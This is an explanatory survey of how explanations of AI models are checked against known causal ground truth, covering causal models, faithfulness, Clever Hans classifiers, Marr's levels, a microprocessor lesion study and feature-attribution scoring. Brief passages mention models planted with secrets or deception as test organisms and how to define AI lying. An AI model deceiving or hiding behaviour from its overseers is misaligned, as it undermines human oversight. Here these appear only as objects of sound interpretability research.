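# Evaluating explanations of AI models against known causal ground truth

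## What an explanation of a model claims and what it can be checked against

Explainable AI, also called interpretability, is the study of why AI models produce the outputs they do. Most current models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated correction on examples, so no programmer writes the rules the finished model follows. An explanation is a claim about what caused a model's output, or its behaviour more generally.

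Many methods exist for explaining AI models, and they often disagree about the same model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, and several studies that found many of the common metrics unreliable. They attribute much of the problem to the lack of an outside reference, since nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary model. Researchers therefore build or simulate cases in which they know the causal structure in advance, and check explanations against that structure, which is called the ground truth.

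### Explanations as causal claims

Explanations take several forms, and an experimenter could refute any of them by changing something and watching what happens.

| Form | Example of a claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | The word "terrible" lowered this review's rating more than any other word | Deleting the word leaves the rating where it was |
| Concept effect | Changing the applicant's gender lowers the model's score by a fifth | A CV that differs only in gender gets the same score |
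| Circuit | These twelve components produce the behaviour | The behaviour survives when the experimenter switches them off |
| Algorithm | The network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third | Changing the supposed running total does not change the answer to match |
| Text | "The model suspects that this is a test" | Altering the internal state in question changes nothing that such a suspicion should affect |

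Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a heat-map, a coloured overlay that displays attribution scores, is a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others. One can check that claim by erasing the highlighted parts and seeing whether the decision changes. Prose explanations can be checked in a similar way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on a philosophical account of causation in which the content of an explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if someone altered the state it explains.

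### The causal vocabulary, on three variables

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, saying how its value follows from its causes and from chance. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. Let *I* be an applicant's income and *S* the applicant's savings, both in thousands of dollars, and let *Y* be the score:

- *I* = *U₁*
- *S* = 0.5 × *I* + *U₂*
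- *Y* = 2 × *I*

The *U* terms stand for whatever the equations leave out, such as luck or thrift, and we assume *U₂* averages zero. Two of the equations describe people, and the equation for *Y* describes the bank's program. Across applicants, savings and scores rise together because income drives both.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the system runs as usual. In the standard notation, do(*S* = 50) replaces the equation for savings with the value 50, which does not change the score. The intervention do(*I* = 60) brings the score to 120 and average savings to 30.

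A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. For example, suppose an applicant has an income of 40, savings of 26 and a score of 80, and we want to know what the savings and score would have been with an income of 60. We first recover this applicant's chance term by subtracting half of 40 from 26, which leaves 6. We then set income to 60 and run the equations again, which gives savings of 36 and a score of 120. The savings are above the average of 30 for that income because the applicant's thrift, represented by the chance term, carries over.

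Observations, interventions and counterfactuals support claims of different strength, a ranking that the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this ranking to language models that refuse harmful requests. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, a researcher may claim only that refusal can be read from that layer. If overwriting the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the prompts tried, but not that the activity is *the* refusal mechanism. The claim that a particular successful attack would have failed if the activity had been different is a counterfactual about a single run.

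Joshi and colleagues complain that published work often describes the weakest kind of evidence in language that suits only the stronger kinds. A researcher who says that a component "mediates" or "controls" a behaviour has made a causal claim, whatever the evidence behind it. They also hold that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for a simple edit to a deterministic network, since anyone can rerun the same prompt with one value changed. The difficulty is real for claims about a concept such as honesty, which nobody knows how to adjust on its own.

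### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that the application was turned down because of low savings, when the score never used savings. The explanation is false, but most people would find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

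The distinction rules out some common ways of evaluating explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also argue that testing whether explanations improve users' decisions does not measure faithfulness. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

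Experiments support the distinction between an explanation's plausibility and its fidelity to the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that use explanations to steer classifiers away from a known shortcut. Methods that made the explanations more plausible did not improve their fidelity to the model as consistently, and one method made the classifier more robust to changes in the shortcut, but fidelity fell. Without a known answer, researchers can measure faithfulness only through indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the results can change from one task or model to another.

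### Why the weights are not an answer key

Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post on causal explanation, calls the scarcity of ground truth something of a paradox, because a deep learning model is a closed, deterministic system and anyone with the code can walk through each operation. Engineers can read off every causal relation in a network, which physicians cannot do for a patient.

The post's example is a small network that adds three numbers without error. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, keeps the third separate, and then combines them. It might instead add the last two first, or all three at once. All these procedures give 9 for the inputs 1, 3 and 5. The weights determine every multiplication the network performs, but none of them is labeled "running total". Someone has to propose which part of the network holds the running total and then test the proposal by intervention.

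A complete causal account of a model is available in terms of multiplications, but people ask whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. One way to sort these levels of description is the cognitive scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry them out. Ground truth for a useful explanation has to be a known answer stated in the same terms as the explanation.

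### The data's causes and the model's causes

A known answer might describe either the process that generated the data or the process inside the model. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a case in which the two differ. They compared two highly accurate image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, the heat-map of one classifier, a deep neural network, was brightest on the horse and rider. The heat-map of the other, an older design based on image statistics called Fisher vectors, was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source.

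Interventions confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply weakened its "horse" prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Newer designs can also rely on such marks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a deep network that used watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons.

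A heat-map that highlights the tag is right if the ground truth is what made this classifier answer "horse", but wrong if the ground truth is what makes a picture a picture of a horse. In the first case, a heat-map that highlighted the animal would be wrong. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make the same distinction and note that most evaluations of explanation methods use the model's own process as the ground truth, including any spurious correlations it relies on.

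The choice can reverse a ranking of methods. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied Shapley values, which split a prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is how much the expected output shifts when that feature becomes known, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features. In the observational version, a known feature also counts as evidence about the unknown ones, so savings would get credit in the bank example. The interventional version removes this dependence between features, so savings would get zero.

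Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults on real loans, then changed each applicant's top-ranked features to average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. To test the rankings against the process that generated the data, rather than against the model, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

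Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation of a model cannot establish how the phenomenon itself works, however good the model is. Researchers check a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the explanation matches the phenomenon's actual causes. For example, a faithful explanation of an accurate model of drug response can, with some outside support, suggest a gene worth studying, but it cannot show that the gene causes the response.

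### The true causal model as the standard

In the March 2026 position paper *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi argues that the causal model governing a system is the ground truth for explanations of it. Explanations are commonly said to have no ground truth, but Karimi says researchers have mostly not tried to find it. The paper sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two concern the data (what explains their distribution, what factors generate them), two concern the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work), and two concern a decision (why this one was made, why it would have differed for another input). The paper counts an answer as fully correct only when it matches the prediction of the true structural causal model. Karimi offers two theorems. The first is that the true model suffices to answer all six questions, and the second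 is that any model that differs from it in an equation or in its chance terms gets at least one wrong.

For ground truth, Karimi's theorems use the structural causal model of the data-generating process. Elsewhere, Karimi refers questions about the data to the world's causal model and questions about internal architecture to the AI model's own, and the proofs count a network's hidden layers among the variables. All of this makes sense if we read the ground truth as a single large causal model that contains both the world and the network. If it covers only the data-generating process, the sufficiency theorem fails, because someone could know everything about how tagged photographs of horses come about and still not know whether a given classifier uses the tag. The two classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared learned the task from the same photographs but relied on different things.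 Questions about decisions often require knowledge of both the AI model and the world. For example, an applicant rejected by a bank who asks what to change needs the bank's formula and some knowledge of how income, savings and other factors affect one another.

The necessity theorem is weaker than it looks, because its proof assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Karimi presents the results as a normative ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers approximate but rarely have. Read this way, the paper defines the goal but doesn't make it easier to reach. Karimi grants that data alone often fit several causal graphs, that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns, and that a perfect causal model over pixels would help nobody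 until someone translated it into concepts people use.

### Three ways to get a known answer

If the true causal model of an ordinary system is out of reach, researchers can arrange for a system whose causes they know.

One way is to simulate the data. FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, is an example that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend to tables and time series. The birds consist of parts such as beaks and wings, and particular parts determine the class. To find how much the wings mattered to a trained model *f* on a picture *x*, the experimenter draws the same bird without wings and takes the difference in output:

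*g* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without wings)

Removing the wings from a photograph would mean painting over them, and the model might react to the paint. Simulation avoids this problem, but experimenters may mistake the rule that generated the data for the rule the model learned. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticize several earlier benchmarks for defining the correct answer without reference to the model. Their own formula also has a limit. When either of two parts is enough to produce the model's output, removing one at a time changes nothing, so both parts get a score of zero.

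Researchers can also build the model themselves, by writing its weights by hand or training it to follow an algorithm chosen beforehand. Stanford AI Lab describes such training for the adding network, which has to give the algorithm's answer even after the trainer replaces the running total with one from another sum. The known answer then includes the network's internal steps. The drawback is that a network forced to follow a known algorithm may be organised quite differently from one trained without this constraint, and nobody can be sure that an unconstrained network learned the expected algorithm.

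The remaining way to get ground truth is to plant a behaviour in an otherwise ordinary model, for example by training it to rely on a watermark or keep a secret. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the laboratory animals used in biology. It can be as large and messy as a commercial model. But the experimenter knows little about it beyond the planted behaviour, so they can check whether a tool finds that behaviour but not whether the tool's other findings are correct.

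### What a precise definition adds

An argument from online forums on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, sets a further condition on all such tests. It builds on an idea in the essay *Why Agent Foundations?*. Engineers who want a device to leak no information by radio might require zero correlation between the leaked signal and the internal ones, but a clever eavesdropper could still extract information through more complicated statistics. Requiring zero mutual information instead would prevent any eavesdropper from learning anything from the leak. The essay calls a formulation that holds up in this way the "True Name" of a concept.

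Contributors to the forums applied the idea to interpretability. Interpreting a network means reading some of its numbers as something, such as the Fourier components of a signal, a representation of a car, or a search for ways to reach a goal. Judging whether the reading is correct requires knowing what would count as that thing. Fourier components have an exact definition, which is why small networks that do clock arithmetic make good test cases. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a goal, so these contributors argue that there is no known correct answer against which to check a method that claims to find goals. The same problem affects less ambitious methods, such as those that attribute a model's output to its input features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* notes that researchers have not agreed on what "attribution" means, so it modifies datasets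 in ways that determine the correct attributions.

Critics reply that some useful concepts, such as "crab", may have no exact definition, and that an exact definition may miss what people care about. A single test also doesn't need one. For example, an experimenter who has trained a model to rely on a watermark only has to recognise whether an explanation points to the watermark. The case for requiring a definition is stronger when someone concludes that a tool which found planted secrets will also find deception that arose by itself. That conclusion depends on what the planted and natural cases have in common, which can't be stated without defining deception.

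## Levels of analysis in cognitive science and the explanations each level calls for

Cognitive scientists often classify an explanation by what it describes. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) proposed four nearly independent levels for studying the nervous system: the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms an algorithm relies on, and the hardware that implements those mechanisms. The version in general use, from Marr's book *Vision* (1982), has three levels.

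### Marr's cash register

Marr explains the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, an explanation has to cover both that the register adds prices and why. Marr derives the reason from what shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, paying for two piles separately does not change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. These four rules don't quite define addition, though Marr calls it a theorem that they do. A register that took the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would obey all four. The rules would define addition if they also required that raising one item's price raise the total by the same amount.

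An explanation at the algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and the steps it takes to total the prices. Most registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. Adding with Roman numerals would be much harder. An explanation at the implementational level describes the physical parts. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, with pencil marks instead of wires and transistors.

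Because the levels constrain one another only loosely, an explanation can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, Marr and Poggio had a theory of what the brain must compute to judge depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes, and in 1976 they published an algorithm for computing it. They later concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use that algorithm, and in 1979 they proposed another while keeping their theory of what the brain computes.

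Some phenomena call for a particular level of explanation. The afterimage that follows a bright light is explained mainly by the eye's physical machinery. A line drawing of a cube can seem to flip between two orientations. A neural circuit with two stable states explains part of this effect, but a full explanation must also mention that the drawing fits two different solid cubes. Marr saw no use in explaining the fast Fourier transform, a procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies, in terms of the transistors of the computer that runs it, because doing so is too difficult.

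### One function, two algorithms

A very small network can show what each level requires of a known answer. Suppose it computes exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when two bits *a* and *b* differ and 0 when they match. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. The light must be off when both switches are down, and flipping either switch must change it. These two requirements determine the output for all four combinations of switch positions, so they explain both what the function is and why the stairs need it.

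There are at least two ways to compute XOR:

- *Either but not both*: (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)
- *One without the other*: (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

| *a* | *b* | *a* OR *b* | *a* AND *b* | *a* AND NOT *b* | *b* AND NOT *a* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

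The formulas agree on every input, so nobody can tell from the network's answers which one it follows. Someone who writes down either formula may not be claiming anything about steps. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that using a particular formalism does not commit a researcher to a particular level. The formula might describe only the last column of the table, or the columns in between as well.

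Now suppose an engineer builds the network with two neurons between the inputs and the output. Neuron 1 turns on when at least one input is 1, and neuron 2 turns on when both inputs are 1. The output is 1 when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. This network uses *either but not both*, because the engineer made it that way.

An experimenter who doesn't know the design can find this out by intervening. On the input (1, 1), both neurons are on and the output is 0. When the experimenter reruns that input with neuron 2 set to 0, its value on (1, 0), the output changes to 1. *Either but not both* predicts this change, since the OR is still 1 and the AND is now 0. *One without the other* wrongly predicts an output of 0 if neuron 1 stands for "*a* without *b*" and neuron 2 for "*b* without *a*", because the first is 0 on (1, 1) and the second is 0 on (1, 0).

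There are 16 ways to pair an input with another input that supplies neuron 2's value. The correct algorithm predicts the output for all 16 pairs, while the wrong one does so for 10, whichever of its two steps we assign to neuron 2. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. Since a wrong algorithm can score as high as 10 out of 16, an algorithm's score means little unless we also know what the alternatives would score.

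An implementational claim is about specific parts, for example that neuron 2 carries the AND. Suppose the engineer builds a second network with a spare copy of the AND in neuron 3, so that either copy can turn the output off. The algorithm is the same, but an explanation that mentions only neuron 2 is now incomplete. Switching off neuron 2 alone would not reveal its role, because neuron 3 would still turn the output off. The same redundancy problem affects the FunnyBirds scores.

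| Level | Claim about the network | Known answer needed | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | It outputs 1 when the bits differ | The network's output for every input | Share of inputs for which the description gives the network's output |
| Algorithmic | It computes an OR and an AND, then combines them | The intermediate variables and the rules that connect them | Share of interventions whose results the algorithm predicts |
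| Implementational | Neuron 2 carries the AND | A list of the parts that carry each variable | How many of the named parts are on the list, and how many listed parts are missing |

None of these scores measures the "why" in Marr's computational level. A network that controls a staircase light could have the same weights as one that checks whether two answers match, so explaining why a network performs its computation requires information from outside the network.

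We can also infer little about the other levels from a correct claim at one level. "Both hidden neurons are necessary" is true of the engineer's first network, but it would also be true of a two-neuron network that used the *one without the other* method. Linguists similarly disagree about whether language models can explain how people process sentences. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to critics who use Marr's levels to argue that a model may match human behaviour at the computational level without sharing the algorithm or the implementation.

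### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular algorithm. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states under which each change in the system matched a step of the algorithm. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition was trivial, because with enough freedom in the mapping almost anything would count as running almost any program.

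Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer with a stricter requirement that covers interventions as well as ordinary runs. Let *L* be the system, such as a network, and *H* the algorithm, both written as causal models. One function, τ, translates states of the system into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, translates interventions on the system into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention *i* in a chosen set, the following must hold:

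τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

In the XOR network, *i* might force neuron 2 to 0, and ω(*i*) would then force the AND to 0. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if running the altered network and translating its state gives the same result as running the altered algorithm. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system carries out a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, perhaps after the system is redescribed in different variables.

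Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The proposed algorithm decides whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons handle each pair. When the inputs are bits, each neuron detects one of the two ways they can differ. No single neuron represents "same", but the two neurons have equal values when the objects match. In a network trained on the task, researchers found the algorithm's variables only after rotating the coordinates of its activity, because each variable was spread over many neurons.

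The same paper sets three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property, such as two faces having the same expression. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. An experimenter can cause such an error by showing the network two smiling faces while forcing the variable for "same" to 0. The network then answers as if the expressions differed.

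If any redescription of the network is allowed, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, which is again Putnam and Searle's worry. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept this when the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour. They want tighter limits on redescription when an explanation has to predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child really uses the proposed algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

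The computational description has the same problem. "The bits differ" and "the number of ones is odd" describe the same function on two bits, but for (1, 1, 1) the first is false and the second is true. Testing the two-bit network cannot determine which description to extend to three bits.

### The levels in research on neural networks

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use deception to show how the levels divide a research problem. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system, what function lying serves, and which inputs and internal states lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce an answer. At the implementational level, they would look for the circuits responsible. He, Achterberg and colleagues find that interpretability researchers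 have mostly worked on implementation and neglected the computational level, where a definition of deception would have to come from.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that the search for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models should start from behaviour. They consider matching internal features or circuits to these everyday categories too fragile.

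Researchers can use a computational-level explanation to predict a model's behavior without examining its internals. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) start from the training objective, which for language models is mainly to predict the next word or word fragment. A system trained this way should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. Its accuracy in decoding a simple cipher was 51% when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

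These results support the claim that the objective influenced the model's behaviour, but they do not show the steps that led GPT-4 to miscount. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) argues that a training objective describes the pressure on a system but not the resulting system, so language models need an algorithmic explanation too. The objective is also unreliable as ground truth for what a model has learned. For example, the horse classifier was trained to recognise horses but relied on a source tag.

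Finding the parts responsible for a behaviour can leave a similar gap. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that many studies treat locating a component as a full explanation of a mechanism. In work they cite on how GPT models recall facts, researchers had located layers that carry factual information, but intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain regions process speech, but they understood what each region does much better once they had a theory of the steps involved. Vilas and colleagues recommend using findings at each level to narrow the search at the others.

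### Do the levels blur?

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds Marr's scheme useful but calls it a leaky abstraction, because researchers have to justify where they draw the lines between levels in a language model. For example, Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementational level, together with artificial neurons, and recommend studying algorithms through behaviour, such as patterns of error. One could equally treat a circuit as part of the algorithm and reserve the implementational level for processors and memory chips. "The algorithm" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the training procedure or the procedure that the trained network follows.

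In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Marr's collaborator Poggio (2012) says that any complete list of levels is arbitrary, and adds learning and evolution above the computational level. A colleague, Keith Nishihara, suggested to Poggio that learning should instead have its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. Nishihara's version suits language models well because it separates how training works from how the trained model works, so researchers can ask all three kinds of question about each.

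For a test against a known answer, the labels matter less than the details of the claim. The claim "Neuron 2 carries the AND" identifies a part and a variable, so an experimenter can test it without deciding whether neurons count as hardware. Angelou's objection is stronger when researchers compare studies, because "we found the algorithm" may mean a set of components in one study and a sequence of steps in another. He and his colleagues suggest that each study should state the level of its main claim. Stating which variables and interventions the claim covers would also help.

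### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand at every level. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of its roughly 3,500 transistors and record or alter any of them. As behaviours, they used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and simulated ten seconds of each as it started up, with nobody playing.

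The processor's workings were already known and form a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its stored values or sends a signal out. It adds numbers with an arithmetic unit that contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this hierarchy each method would recover.

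They first analyzed the wiring with a program that groups components by their connections. It sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into types, and several types matched real roles, such as storing a value or inverting a signal. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the groups did not reveal how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording next lesioned the chip one transistor at a time, the equivalent of damaging single brain cells. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. Those 186 perform simple operations such as adding bits, and the program in memory is what makes the game Donkey Kong, so it would be wrong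 to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The lesions correctly identified which transistors were necessary but, as with the two hidden neurons in the XOR network, did not show what they computed.

Recordings of the chip's activity were no easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a neuron firing and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five examples shown directly helped set it. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent was very poor at predicting how many would fire together. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

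Another method, Granger causality, tests whether past values of one signal help predict another. It correctly identified that the registers, which hold values temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it failed to detect the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

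Finally, Jonas and Kording used a statistical method to summarise the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the processor, but finding them explains little about how it processes information. The match may also make the method look better than it is, because Jonas and Kording chose six patterns by hand as the easiest number to interpret.

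They concluded that the methods found interesting structure, often strikingly similar to findings from real brains, but fell well short of a satisfying understanding. In Marr's terms, several findings were correct at the implementational level, but no method recovered the algorithm, which is the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering, since even intervening on the processor could not explain how it worked. The study compared the findings with what electrical engineering students learn about processors, but it gave no overall score, so it doesn't show which method came closest.

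Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, but most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to understand. The chip is deterministic, has far fewer parts and gives experimenters complete access. They therefore recommend testing methods on complex artificial systems with known workings before relying on those methods to study brains. They also note that artificial neural networks pose a similar reverse-engineering problem.

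They also suggest what might have worked better. Lesions would have been more informative if the experimenters had controlled the program, for instance by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. Methods that look for hierarchical structure might have recovered more of the design. The most obvious help would have been a better theory, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

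## Scoring claims about which input features mattered

Feature attributions are easier to score than Jonas and Kording's findings about the microprocessor. An attribution gives each input feature, such as a word, a pixel or a table column, a number for its influence on the model's output. An experimenter can compare these numbers with a list, fixed in advance, of the features that matter.

The experiments below test a handful of common methods:

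| Method | How it scores a feature |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes when the feature changes slightly |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients as the input moves from a baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value |
| DeepLIFT | Compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input and traces the differences back to the features |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input |
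| SHAP | Estimates the feature's Shapley value, its share of the prediction |
| RISE | Hides random parts of the input many times and averages the effects |

If the known answer is a set of features, precision is the share of the explanation's top features that belong to the set, and recall is the share of the set that appears among those top features. An explanation that selected every feature would have perfect recall, so recall means little without precision. If the known answer includes the size of each feature's influence, researchers can also compare the explanation's ranking of the features with the true ranking (rank correlation) or measure the distance between the explanation's scores and the true sizes.

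These measures can disagree. Suppose the true influences of four features are 4, 2, 0 and 0:

| Explanation | Precision of top two | Share of score on true features | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| B: 2, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| C: 4, 1, 3, 0 | 0.5 | 63% | 0.79 | 3.2 |

Explanation A has the right proportions but doubles every number. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so it ranks A first, while Euclidean distance ranks it last. Precision gives A and B the same score, although B puts the features in the wrong order. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, found that the choice of measure also changed the ranking of real methods. LIME and a similar method called MAPLE swapped places between cosine and Euclidean distance.

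### A feature that only cancels noise

A more basic disagreement concerns which features belong on the list. Suppose a shop weighs fruit in bowls of various weights. Let *z* be the weight of the fruit and *d* the weight of the bowl, both measured as differences from the average. The two are independent and vary equally. A model has to predict the weight of the fruit from the reading on the scale and the recorded weight of the bowl:

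- *x₁* = *z* + *d* (the reading)
- *x₂* = *d* (the bowl)
- *y* = *z* (the target)

The best model is *f* = *x₁* − *x₂*, which equals *z* and makes no errors. The bowl's weight alone does not help predict the fruit's weight, since heavy and light bowls hold the same amount of fruit on average. But without the bowl's weight, the best guess is half the reading, which leaves half the variance in the fruit's weight unexplained. Statisticians call a feature like *x₂* a suppressor variable.

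If we raise *x₂* by 1 and hold *x₁* fixed, the model's output falls by 1. An attribution to *x₂* is therefore correct about the model, but it would be scored as wrong if the ground truth were the set of features related to the target. Using a heavier bowl would instead raise both inputs equally and leave the output unchanged.

Both versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared give the suppressor, here the bowl, a nonzero value. If the fruit is 3 grams heavier than average and the bowl is 5 grams heavier, then the reading is *x₁* = 8, the bowl is *x₂* = 5 and the output is *f* = 3. The interventional version gives 8 to the reading and −5 to the bowl. In the observational version, the expected output is 0 when we know neither feature, 4 when we know only the reading, 0 when we know only the bowl and 3 when we know both. Averaging over the two orders of revealing the features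 gives the reading (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 and the bowl (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5.

Other methods behave similarly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for popular methods on a two-feature classification problem, and most of the methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats this as a defect, because someone might act on such an explanation and change a feature that has no effect on the target. That is a good reason not to use attributions to decide what to change in the world. But an explanation that gave the bowl zero would hide that the model fails when someone records the wrong bowl.

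### Marking explanations against the data

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one statistically related to the target, and reports that many popular methods do poorly by this standard. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to harder problems. They generated 64-by-64-pixel images, each with a T-shaped block, an L-shaped block, or both on a noisy background. In one problem, a network had to tell a T from an L in any position and orientation. In another, every image contained both shapes. In one class, the shapes were both lighter or both darker than the background, and in the other, one was lighter and one darker. The correct explanation was the set of pixels in the shapes.

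The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can estimate the noise within a shape from the pixels beside it, which are called suppressors.

Clark and his colleagues scored sixteen methods by precision and by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to shift the explanation's scores onto the correct pixels. They also scored four baselines that don't use the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases. With these backgrounds, one of the edge detectors, the Laplace filter, beat nearly every explanation method on both problems described above. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a public leaderboard for such tests and concludes that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines.

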